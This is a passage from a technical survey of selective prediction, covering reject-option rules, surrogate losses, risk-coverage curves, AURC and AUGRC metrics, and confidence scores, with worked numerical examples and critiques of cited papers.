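With $d = 0.2$, the machine should answer groups 1 and 3 and defer the rest, for a total loss of 55 (15 from errors and 40 from deferrals). The plug-in rule instead answers groups 1 and 2, for a loss of 75. No single cut-off can reduce the loss below 65, because group 2 has a higher estimate than group 3, so any cut-off low enough to include group 3 also includes group 2. Separate cut-offs of 0.91 for "ill" and 0.62 for "healthy" reduce the loss to 55. At 50% coverage, using two cut-offs instead of one reduces the number of errors in 200 answers from 35 to 15.

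Fumera and colleagues therefore give each class its own threshold, and report a proof that for any rejection rate some set of thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single one. This follows immediately, since equal thresholds are Chow's rule. Class thresholds can be more accurate than a single threshold when the posteriors are estimated with error, but not always. If the errors leave all the top posteriors in the right order, moving the single threshold is enough. Class thresholds also can't help when the model gives two cases the same label but ranks them in the wrong order.

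To find the thresholds, they start with no rejections and repeatedly raise whichever threshold adds the most accuracy per extra rejection, which may miss the best combination. They tested this on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in Britain, with five classes such as carrots and bare soil. Class thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%, for both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network. However, they set the thresholds on the same test pixels they used for the comparison. Five thresholds will normally fit a data set better than one, so the experiment is weak evidence that class thresholds would be more accurate on new images.

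Even with perfect probabilities, each class can need its own threshold if the user limits the error rate for each class separately. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves that the best two-class rule then assigns one label when the likelihood ratio is high, assigns the other when it is low, and abstains in between.

### A hinge loss with a reject option

Since Chow's rule only needs to know which side of the cut-off a case falls on, one could skip the probabilities and search directly for the rule with the lowest total cost on the training examples. This cost jumps whenever a case changes sides, which makes the search computationally infeasible for most families of rules. The usual way round this is to minimise a *surrogate loss*, a substitute that is easier to minimise. A surrogate is consistent if minimising its expected value, over the whole population and all possible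 functions, leads to the same decisions as Chow's rule. (Many papers call such a loss "calibrated", which has nothing to do with calibrated confidence scores.)

Bartlett and Wegkamp adapted the hinge loss, the standard loss for support vector machines. The classifier computes a real number $h(x)$, answers with its sign, and abstains when $|h(x)|$ is at most some $\delta$. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the product $z = y\,h(x)$ is positive when the sign is right. The loss is

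$$\varphi_d(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - \frac{1-d}{d}\,z & \text{if } z < 0 \\ 1 - z & \text{if } 0 \le z < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } z \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

At $d = 0.2$, the loss is four times as steep on the wrong side of zero as on the right side. To see why this works, take an input whose positive class has probability $p$. The expected loss as a function of $h$ consists of straight pieces that meet at −1, 0 and 1, so one of these points is a minimum. The values there are $p/d$, $1$ and $(1-p)/d$. Multiplying them by $d$ gives $p$, $d$ and $1-p$, the expected costs of answering "negative", abstaining and answering "positive".

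The ordinary hinge loss is the case $d = 0.5$. Its expected values at scores of $-1$, 0 and 1 are $2p$, 1 and $2(1-p)$, so a score of zero is never strictly best. The minimising score indicates which class is more likely but not whether the probability is above 0.8, and thresholding the score can't recover that information.

Consistency describes what happens when the expected surrogate loss is minimised exactly, which a finite data set does not allow. Bartlett and Wegkamp show that with $\delta = 1/2$ the excess cost over Chow's rule is at most $2d$ times the excess surrogate loss, so a rule with nearly minimal surrogate loss also has nearly minimal cost. Their bound on the excess surrogate loss has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows, at a rate between $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1}$ for the simplest families of functions, and it shrinks faster when few cases lie near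 the cut-offs. The second arises because the learner searches a limited family, such as linear functions, and more data does not reduce it.

In *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008) proposed a related loss that focuses on estimating the probabilities near the two cut-offs. This is a compromise between the plug-in rule and learning only the decision.

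### A separate rejector

When the score must come from a limited family of functions, the best score for choosing a label may be a bad one for deciding when to abstain. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives an example with one measurement and a linear score that changes sign at a point $\theta$. The cases to reject all lie below a second point, to the left of $\theta$. A rule that rejects scores near zero rejects a strip on both sides of $\theta$, which doesn't match the correct region at any width.

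They therefore learn two functions together: $h(x)$, whose sign is the answer, and a rejector $q(x)$, with the machine abstaining when $q(x) \le 0$. One of their surrogates, with its constants set to make it consistent, is

$$\max\left\{\,1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(q(x) - y\,h(x)\big),\;\; d\Big(1 - \frac{q(x)}{1-2d}\Big),\;\; 0\right\}.$$

The first term is large when the classifier accepts a case and gets it wrong, and the second is large when it abstains. The excess cost is at most $1/((1-d)(1-2d))$ times the excess surrogate loss. This factor is about 2 at $d = 0.2$ but 18 at $d = 0.45$, so the guarantee is much looser at the higher value.

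Cortes and colleagues also prove a form of consistency for limited families of functions, but only when some available classifier and rejector together answer every case correctly and never abstain. The result therefore doesn't cover any problem in which a reject option is useful. Their finite-sample bound includes a penalty for the complexity of the rejector as well as the classifier, so allowing a more flexible set of rejectors loosens the bound.

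In their experiments on seven small data sets, the method had a lower average loss than Bartlett and Wegkamp's on six at $d = 0.25$, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On a skin-classification data set, the loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043. When they adjusted the older method to reject the same share of cases as the new one, its error rate on the accepted cases was 13.5%, against 3.0% for the new method. On the liver data set, the new method rejected 98% of cases and had a loss of 0.248, barely below the 0.25 that would result from rejecting everything.

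The approach is harder to extend beyond two classes. Charoenphakdee and colleagues cite 2019 work that found the multiclass version was not consistent, and that thresholding the confidence of an ordinary network could beat it in practice.

### One cost-sensitive classifier per class

An approach based on cost-sensitive classifiers does extend to many classes. The two-class version trains one classifier with its boundary at $p = d$ and another with its boundary at $p = 1 - d$. In *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, Sousa and Cardoso (2018) point out that if the two classifiers learn independently, their boundaries can cross, and the classifiers then contradict each other in part of the input space. Sousa and Cardoso instead train both boundaries as a single problem that forces them not to intersect.

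For $K$ classes, Charoenphakdee and colleagues train one score $g_k(x)$ per class, which should be positive only if that class has a posterior above $1 - d$. Given any ordinary two-class surrogate $\phi$, the loss on an example with label $y$ is

$$d\,\phi\big(g_y(x)\big) + (1-d)\sum_{k \ne y} \phi\big(-g_k(x)\big).$$

At $d = 0.2$, wrongly claiming a case for a class counts four times as much as failing to claim it, so a claim is worthwhile only if the class's posterior probability is above 80%. The classifier answers if exactly one class has a positive score and abstains otherwise. Two classes can't both have posteriors above 80%, so perfect scores would never be positive for more than one class. Scores learned from finite data can be, even when the learning method is consistent.

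The loss is consistent exactly when $\phi$ is consistent for ordinary two-class problems, so $\phi$ can be the hinge loss or a loss that copes better with wrong labels. With a quarter of the training labels flipped at random, the sigmoid version had the lowest cost in most of the experiments, while some other methods did worse than rejecting everything. In the multiclass tests, the plug-in rule with a softmax network had almost the same cost whatever the value of $d$. The network was so overconfident, even after an attempt to correct this, that it failed to reject the ambiguous cases.

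### Rejection from density ratios

All of these surrogates build $d$ into the training, so a new rejection cost means training again. Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, avoid this by keeping a trained classifier fixed and looking for a distribution of inputs that would suit it better. Let $P$ be the real distribution of inputs and $r(x)$ the expected loss from answering on $x$. They choose $Q$ to minimise

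$$E_Q[r(X)] + \lambda\, D(P, Q),$$

where $D$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$ and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away. With the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence as the measure, the solution multiplies the density of each input by a weight $w(x)$ proportional to $e^{-r(x)/\lambda}$, and the machine abstains where this ratio is low.

The weight always falls as $r(x)$ rises, so thresholding the weight is equivalent to thresholding $r(x)$, and the optimal rule is still Chow's. The estimation problem also remains, because Soen and colleagues compute $r(x)$ from the classifier's own calibrated probabilities. Their method is mainly more convenient, since one fit works for every threshold. On handwritten digits, it took about half an hour for all five rounds of cross-validation, while a competing method could take two hours for one round at a single rejection cost.

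Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, reweights inputs and labels jointly. Each input's weight is then proportional to the average of $e^{-\ell/\lambda}$ over its possible labels, where $\ell$ is the loss. Under 0-1 loss this average is $1 - r(x)(1 - e^{-1/\lambda})$, which again falls as $r(x)$ rises, so the inputs keep the order Chow's rule gives them. With other losses the order can change, because a rare but very large loss affects this average less than it affects the expected loss.

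Soen works out the case of a log loss measured against the true posterior. The machine then abstains when the Bhattacharyya divergence, a measure of the gap between the true and estimated class probabilities, is large. With suitably matched thresholds, it rejects only cases that the corresponding KL rule also rejects. This rule has a different goal from Chow's. If a model correctly gave the smudged digit a 70% chance of being a 1, the divergence would be zero, and the machine would answer despite the 30% chance of error. The result is also purely theoretical so far, because computing the divergence requires knowing the true posterior.

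Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use a different ratio: the density $p_c(x)$ of inputs that the classifier gets right, divided by the density $p_w(x)$ of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, a cut-off on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong answers for any given share of right answers rejected. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} = \frac{P(\text{right} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}.$$

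The last factor is the same for every input, so the ideal ordering is again by probability of error, but the method of estimating it changes. Heng and Soh divide labelled examples into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, then measure whether a new case is closer to the first group or the second in the network's internal features. This method doesn't require calibrated outputs, but it does require misclassified examples, and a network that has memorised its training labels makes no errors on the training data.

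On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, they tested an image classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Averaged over all coverage levels, selective risk was 9.1% with the softmax response and 4.6% with a nearest-neighbour version of their score. The gap between the network's two largest raw outputs, which needs no extra labelled data, alone gave 4.8%, and combining the two scores gave 4.0%. On Amazon reviews, the nearest-neighbour score had a slightly higher risk than the softmax response (12.4% against 12.2%), and the best combination gave 11.9%.

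## How is the trade-off between risk and coverage measured?

Heng and Soh compared confidence scores by averaging selective risk over all coverage levels. Their average summarises a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. In the five-band example, the curve starts with a threshold so high that the machine accepts only band A. As the threshold falls, the machine accepts one more band at a time.

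| Coverage | Errors among accepted cases | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 12 of 400 | 3% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 42 of 600 | 7% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 102 of 800 | 12.75% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 192 of 1,000 | 19.2% | 19.2% |

Both risks end at 19.2%, the machine's error rate when it answers every case. A hospital that tolerates 5% errors among accepted diagnoses can use the selective-risk curve to find its coverage. It can accept bands A and B plus 80 cases from band C, or 48% of all cases. The other curve shows how many wrong diagnoses go unnoticed, which is 102 in every 1,000 incoming cases at 80% coverage.

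Chow found that the slope of the generalised-risk curve gives the threshold. The slope is 0.30 between 60% and 80% coverage, where the machine is adding band D. The selective-risk curve doesn't show this figure directly, since it rises only from 7% to 12.75% over the same range.

Researchers in character recognition drew such curves long before they were called risk-coverage curves. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed a test in which more than 25 organisations ran their systems on 58,646 handwritten digits. They plotted the error rate among accepted digits against the share rejected, which gives a risk-coverage curve with the horizontal axis reversed. In a typical system, about half of the first 2% of digits rejected had been misread. The curve for the system with the lowest error rate went flat almost at once.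 A flat curve means that a system is in effect rejecting at random, so this one read digits well but was poor at identifying its own mistakes.

### Curves that rise at low coverage

If the score ranks answers badly, a stricter threshold can raise selective risk, and the curve rises towards the left. Suppose that a faulty score puts band E on top and leaves the other bands in order. At 20% coverage the machine accepts only band E and is wrong 45% of the time. The selective risk is 23% at 40% coverage, 17% at 60%, 16.5% at 80% and 19.2% at full coverage. A user who starts at full coverage and raises the threshold therefore lowers the risk slightly at first, but then raises it to as much as 45%.

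*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) plots the risk-coverage curve of EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate ImageNet classifier. The network's selective risk never falls below 5%, and it rises again at low coverage. Another network, ViT-L/16-384, reaches a selective risk of 2% at 61.9% coverage. The problem was EfficientNet's confidence score, because when Cattelan and Silva replaced it without retraining the network, selective risk reached 2% at 55.3% coverage.

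Any measured risk-coverage curve is also noisy at its left end, where few cases are accepted. With one accepted case, selective risk can only be 0 or 100%, and one error among the first ten makes it 10%. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) warns that the curve may be incomplete as coverage approaches zero.

### The perfect ranking

To judge a curve, it helps to know the best one possible. Rabanser and Papernot compare each classifier with a ranking that puts every right answer above every wrong one. If the classifier has accuracy $a$, this ranking gives the following accuracy on accepted cases at coverage $c$:

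$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

The perfect ranking accepts every case the classifier gets right, a share $a$ of the total, before any it gets wrong. In the five-band example $a$ is 0.808, so the perfect ranking would have a selective risk of zero at 80% coverage, where the actual risk is 12.75%. At 90% coverage its risk would be 10.2%.

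Label noise, which covers both wrong labels and inputs whose true label varies, makes this curve unattainable. No score can separate right answers from wrong ones on identical inputs, as with the smudged digit. Even the exact posterior in the five-band example has a curve far from the perfect one. Real classifiers also fall short for other reasons, including poor ranking. The bound may therefore be unreachable, and a large gap doesn't prove that a better score exists.

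A classifier can also get closer to the bound by becoming less accurate. Geist and Wilkinson found a system that seemed unusually good at rejecting its own errors. By design, it answered with an illegal character for 90% of the digits it rejected, so nearly all its rejections counted as caught errors. This raised its error rate without rejection and did not improve its results on the digits it accepted.

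### AURC, excess AURC and failure AUROC

Two risk-coverage curves may cross, and then neither classifier is better at every coverage. Researchers who want a single ranking anyway usually compute an area. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, defined the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels:

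$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(c)\,dc.$$

Lower is better. A random ranking has the same selective risk at every coverage, so its AURC equals the classifier's overall error rate $r$. For the perfect ranking, the area is approximately

$$\text{AURC}^* = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

Excess AURC is the difference $\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*$, which is the area between the actual curve and the perfect one. Geifman and colleagues measured an error rate of about 29% at full coverage and 6% at half coverage for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The perfect ranking would have had an AURC of 0.048. In the five-band example, AURC is 0.070 and the perfect value is 0.020, so the excess is 0.050.

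AURC depends on both a classifier's accuracy and how well it ranks its answers by confidence, so the AURC alone doesn't show how much each contributes. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time and ranks its answers at random has an AURC of 0.05, as does one that is wrong 30% of the time and ranks them perfectly.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) show in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* that excess AURC is still sensitive to accuracy, even though subtracting the perfect area was supposed to remove that effect. A random ranking, for example, has an excess of 0.049 at an error rate of 5% and 0.25 at 30%, although it is equally useless in both cases. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to rescale the area so that the perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1. On this scale, the five-band score gets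 0.29.

The failure AUROC does not take accuracy into account. It is the same AUROC used to measure ranking in the discussion of calibration, with ties between a right and a wrong answer counting half. The five-band score has a failure AUROC of 0.79. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues that comparing AUROCs is fair only when the underlying classifier is the same, since otherwise a change in accuracy goes unnoticed. Galil and colleagues, however, chose AUROC to compare 523 ImageNet classifiers of very different accuracy because they wanted to measure ranking separately from accuracy.

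Their example compares two stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Model A has the better AURC (0.05 against 0.23), while model B has the better AUROC (1 against 0.5). Model B suits an investor who can skip most stocks, because it makes no errors at 40% coverage, while model A suits someone who needs a prediction for every stock.

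### How much should a confident error count?

Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. The weights follow from the definition. Suppose a wrong answer enters the accepted set at coverage $c_0$. It stays there at every higher coverage $c$ and adds to the selective risk in proportion to $1/c$, so its total weight is

$$\int_{c_0}^1 \frac{dc}{c} = \ln\frac{1}{c_0}.$$

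Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the same weight and describe AURC as an error rate that weights each error by its rank. Traub and colleagues propose using the area under the generalised-risk curve (AUGRC) instead. An error adds the same amount to this curve at every coverage from $c_0$ upwards, so its weight is only $1 - c_0$.

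| Coverage at which the error enters | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

When 20 cases are ranked by confidence and two are errors, AURC is 0.182 if the errors rank first and last, but 0.072 if they rank tenth and eleventh. The failure AUROC is 0.5 and AUGRC is 0.05 for both rankings.

Traub and colleagues found the same effect on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. They compared the abstention score of a network trained with a method called Deep Gamblers with a score from running a network many times while randomly switching off some of its units. The first system had higher accuracy and a better ranking, but the second had the better AURC. This happened because four of the first system's 446 errors were made with high confidence and produced sharp peaks in its curve below 27%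 coverage. Many of the images behind such confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test set.

For 0-1 loss, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy and the failure AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

If two cases are drawn at random and the second one's score is used as the threshold, AUGRC is the probability that the machine accepts the first case and gets it wrong. When the machine got the second case right, this happens only if a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, which gives the first term. When the machine got both wrong, the first scores higher half the time, which gives the second term.

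With an accuracy of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.85, the two terms of AUGRC are 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0135 and 0.10²/2 = 0.005, which sum to 0.0185. This means that 1.85% of incoming cases end in a silent failure, averaged over all coverage levels. A perfect ranking would reduce this to 0.5%, and a random one would raise it to 5%. Raising the AUROC to 0.90 would lower AUGRC to 0.0140, and raising the accuracy to 0.92 instead would have almost the same effect. Improving either one while holding the other fixed always lowers AUGRC, but does not always lower AURC.

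Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. On five of the six, AUGRC and AURC gave different top-three scores or ranked the same three in a different order. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers score moved from eighth place to third. The rankings were mostly stable when they resampled the test images, so the changes are probably not due to chance. The experiment shows that the choice of measure matters in practice, but it can't show which measure is right. The differences between scores were also sometimes small. On CIFAR-10, all 13 had an AUGRC between about 0.0041 and 0.0056.

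The case for AUGRC seems strong when the aim is to compare methods in general, before anyone has chosen a threshold. However, performance at low coverage hardly affects it. In the five-band example, coverage levels below 40% contribute only 3% of the area. AUGRC also adds nothing to AUROC when comparing two scores for the same classifier. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, points out that the accuracy is then the same for both scores, so AUGRC and AUROC must rank them in the same order.

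### When one operating point matters more

A deployed system uses one threshold at a time, so users who know what error rate or workload they can accept should compare classifiers at that level. Galil and colleagues recommend measuring the largest coverage at which a classifier still meets a required accuracy. For example, EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and AURC than the smaller ViT-B/32-SAM, but it cannot exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM does so at every coverage below 50%. Users who know only a range of coverages can average the selective risk over that range, or use a partial AUGRC, as Traub and colleagues suggest.

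Users also need the system to meet the error rate they chose, and a confidence score that ranks answers well can still miss it. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore reports a second measure alongside excess AURC. It sets a threshold for each of several target error rates, then averages the absolute differences between the targets and the error rates on the test set.

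Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared a single network with the average of two networks on 917 images of cervical cells. Accuracy was 96.6% for the single network and 97.3% for the pair, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pair's AURC was about half as large (0.0022 against 0.0045), and it could accept 72.8% of the images before its first error, against 18.3% for the single network. These two coverage figures are fragile because a single confident error determines each one.

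The pair also missed 14 abnormal cells, while the single network missed 10. AURC doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a missed abnormality and a false alarm equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage and still differ in how much harm their errors do, and that a measure weighting errors by harm can reverse the AURC ranking. Where some errors are more harmful than others, the curve should plot expected harm instead of the error rate. Even then, it would leave out the mistakes people make on the deferred cases.

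### Comparing values from different papers

AURCs from different papers are often not comparable, even for the same dataset. The most common reason is that the classifiers differ in accuracy. Papers also compute the area differently. Geifman and colleagues average the selective risk over all thresholds, while the code of Jaeger and colleagues joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Albzour and Lam also join the points with straight lines, but then divide by the width of the coverage range, which makes their values slightly larger. These choices make little difference on a large test set with a fine grid, but they can matter a lot on a coarse grid. For example, a plain average of the five selective risks in the table above is 0.086, while the exact area is 0.070.

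In cross-validation, researchers split the data into several parts and test on each in turn. They can then either average the AURC over the parts or pool all the predictions and compute it once. Albzour and Lam's single network has an AURC of 0.0045 when averaged over five parts and 0.0072 when pooled. Pooling mixes scores from separately trained networks, whose confidence levels may not match. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) avoids this by computing AURC and AUGRC within each part.

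The definition of risk sometimes varies too. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, report an area under a selective-risk curve for diabetic eye disease, where risk is the share of accepted serious cases that the classifier labels as safe. A lower area means fewer missed patients, but it does not measure false alarms.

Comparisons on a single test set avoid most of these problems, though small differences remain hard to settle. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, notes that the choice of summation rule can change which classifier has the lower AUGRC. He also found that, for pretrained image classifiers, one must read between 68% and 91% of 10,000 test labels to be certain which confidence score has the lowest AUGRC on the full set. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best still required between 50% and 67%. Comparing two classifiers by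 accuracy takes far fewer labels if they mostly agree, because cases on which both give the same answer can't affect the result. Those cases can affect a comparison by AUGRC, since one score may accept a case early and the other late.

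## Which confidence scores rank errors best?

Cattelan and Silva showed with EfficientNet-V2-XL that a new confidence score can greatly improve a classifier's risk-coverage curve without changing its answers. Replacement scores range from simple formulas on the network's outputs to extra networks that predict errors, and the resources they need vary widely.

### Scores from one network

The softmax layer turns a network's raw outputs, called logits and written $z_1, \dots, z_K$, into

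$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The softmax response is the largest $p_j$. The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest.

The softmax response and the logit margin can disagree when there are many classes. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes and, for one photograph, the top logit is 5 above each of the other 999. The margin is 5, but the softmax response is only 0.13 because the 999 small contributions add up. For another photograph, the top logit is 0.5 above its nearest rival and all the others are negligible. The margin is 0.5 and the softmax response is 0.62, so the two scores rank the photographs in opposite orders. If the softmax outputs were true posteriors, Chow's rule would use the softmax response. But if the network spreads probability over classes that are not real alternatives, the margin may rank errors better. It did in Heng and Soh's ImageNet tests,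 where its average selective risk was about half that of the softmax response.

Monte Carlo dropout measures how much the output changes when random units of the network are switched off. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv ran each image through the network several times, switching off different units in the last fully connected layer each time, and used the negative variance of the predicted class's output as the confidence score. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the selective risk was more than 20% with this score and about 10% with the softmax response. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the risk-coverage curves for the two scores were nearly identical.

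One likely weakness of the dropout score is that low variance only means the output is stable. If the network gives the smudged digit a 70% chance of being a 1 on every run, the variance is zero, yet the answer is wrong 30% of the time. The 2017 result is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from much older networks and does not apply to other ways of using the runs, such as averaging their probabilities.

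### Scores from several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from a different random start. The ensemble averages their softmax outputs, predicts the class with the highest average, and uses that average as its confidence score. Suppose one network assigns a probability of 0.80 to its answer in each of two cases. Four more networks assign the first answer 0.82, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.79, but assign the second 0.35, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.30. The averages are 0.80 and 0.52, so the ensemble can rank two cases that the single network scored equally. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as a single network, both for training and for each prediction.

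Rabanser and Papernot also list a method that needs less compute because it takes its ensemble from a single training run. It saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, at different stages of training and compares their labels with the final network's. A case gets a high score if its label settled early and a low score if its label was still changing near the end.

ConfidNet, which Corbière and others proposed in 2019, adds a small separate network to a trained classifier. This network takes the classifier's internal features as input and learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the *true* label. For a confident error, the softmax response is high but the true label's probability is low. If that probability is above one half, the classifier's answer must be right. The true label is unknown for a new case, so the small network's prediction serves as the confidence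 score. Like Heng and Soh's method, ConfidNet needs misclassified examples to learn from.

*Towards Better Selective Classification* questions the value of added selection components in general. It attributes the success of networks with a separate selection head, such as SelectiveNet, to a classifier that generalises better, and reports better results from selecting with the classifier's own scores than with the head's.

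### What calibration does to the order

Calibrating the scores with a strictly increasing function keeps the cases in the same order, as squaring them did, so the risk-coverage curve does not change.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example. A language model asked to state its confidence in its answers to medical questions was so overconfident that the best correction compressed the scale from 0 to 1 into a range of 0.38 to 0.62. The correction did not change the risk-coverage curve, and the model still could not reach 75% accuracy at any coverage.

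Their correction was a version of *temperature scaling*, the most common calibration method, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$. With two classes it is strictly increasing in the softmax response, so it never reorders cases. With three or more it can, because the softmax response then depends on several differences between logits:

$$s_T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)/T}}.$$

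Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | −2, −3, −3 | 0, −0.1, −3 |
| Logit margin | 1 | 0.1 |
| Softmax response at $T = 1$ | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| Softmax response at $T = 3$ | 0.411 | 0.428 |

Raising the softmax temperature $T$ gives distant rivals more weight in the top-class probability, which can change how cases rank. For example, case 1 has two rivals whose logits are both 1 below the top logit, while case 2 has one very close rival and one far away. As $T$ approaches zero, only the nearest rival matters, so case 1 ranks higher. The order approaches that of the logit margin, an order that temperature scaling never changes. At very high temperatures, the order approaches that of the top logit minus the average logit, so case 2 ranks higher if its distant rival is far enough away. The temperature that makes the scores match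 observed accuracy may not be the one that ranks cases best.

Temperature scaling swaps the order of any two cases whose scores cross once between a temperature of 1 and the chosen temperature. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, the scores are equal only at a temperature of about 1.7, but case 2 stays ahead at every temperature above that. Rabanser and Papernot argue that the effect must be tiny because two scores can be equal only at isolated temperatures and few inputs will satisfy that condition, but this does not follow, since a pair can stay reordered after its scores cross. Only experiments can show how many pairs change places and whether the new order is better. The results so far conflict. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, while other work from 2022 that Rabanser and Papernot cite found that calibration may make it worse.

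Histogram binning affects the ranking because it creates ties. In the five-band example, suppose bands C and D fall into one bin. Before binning, the classifier accepts A, B and C at 60% coverage, with a selective risk of 7%. After binning, C and D have the same score, so it accepts A, B and a random half of the cases in the bin. The expected number of errors rises from 42 to 57, and the selective risk to 9.5%. Binning changes nothing at 40% coverage, where the whole bin is rejected, or at 80%, where it is all accepted. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function, can create ties in the same way. Rabanser and Papernot's statement that both methods leave the accepted cases unchanged is therefore true only where the cutoff doesn't fall within a new tie.

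### Why real curves fall short of a perfect ranking

In October 2025, Rabanser and Papernot proposed a bound on the gap between a classifier's accuracy on accepted cases and that of a perfect ranking. At coverage $c$, it has five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{other}}.$$

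- Label noise is the average of 1 minus the top posterior over the accepted cases. Even the best possible classifier would make this many errors on them.
- Model limits are the further errors that arise because the classifier does not always choose the most probable class.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. If $a(x)$ is the true probability that the classifier's answer on $x$ is right, it is the average of $a(x)$ over the share $c$ of cases where $a(x)$ is highest, minus its average over the cases actually accepted.
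- Sampling error comes from measuring accuracy on a finite test set of $n$ cases, and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
- The remaining slack covers imperfect training, ties between scores, and distribution shift, which widened the gap in their experiments.

They describe the bound as an error budget that designers can use to find where improvement is possible. For example, a larger network may reduce the model term, and an ensemble may reduce the ranking term.

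The formula has a mistake, though. Rabanser and Papernot compute the model term for two classes as the average difference between $a(x)$ and the probability of class 1. This is zero for any classifier that always answers "1", however bad it is. Suppose class 1 has a probability of 0.4 on every input and the classifier always chooses it. Its accuracy is 40% at every coverage, while a perfect ranking would have an accuracy of 100% at 40% coverage, so the gap there is 0.6. The noise term is 0.4 and the model and ranking terms are zero, so with unlimited test data and no other slack, the bound is 0.4, which is less than the gap.

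Defining the model term as the top posterior minus $a(x)$, averaged over the accepted cases, fixes the mistake. In the example, the term becomes 0.2 and the sum equals the gap. But under this definition, the noise and model terms always add up to the selective risk. The gap can never exceed the selective risk, because no ranking has an accuracy above 100%, so these two terms bound the gap without the ranking term.

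The five-band example shows the double counting. Suppose the classifier always picks the most probable class and uses the faulty score that puts band E first. At 60% coverage, it accepts bands E, A and B and has a selective risk of 17%. With a perfect ranking, it would make no errors at this coverage, so the gap is 17 percentage points. But the noise term is also 17 points and the ranking term is 10, for a total of 27.

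The gap is easy to divide exactly. If the score ranked cases by their true probability of being right, selective risk would be 7%, so 7 points of the gap remain even with the best attainable ranking. The other 10 points are ranking error. The ranking term is therefore useful by itself, even though the five terms do not add up to the gap.

Their experiments show that the gap depends on noise and network size, but not always for the reason given. In a small test, they compared the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's language model Gemma 3, using the probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. Excess AURC was lower for the larger model, falling from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. But accuracy also rose, from 56.2% to 68.9% on ARC-Challenge and from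 59.6% to 74.5% on MMLU, which itself lowers excess AURC because there are fewer errors to rank.

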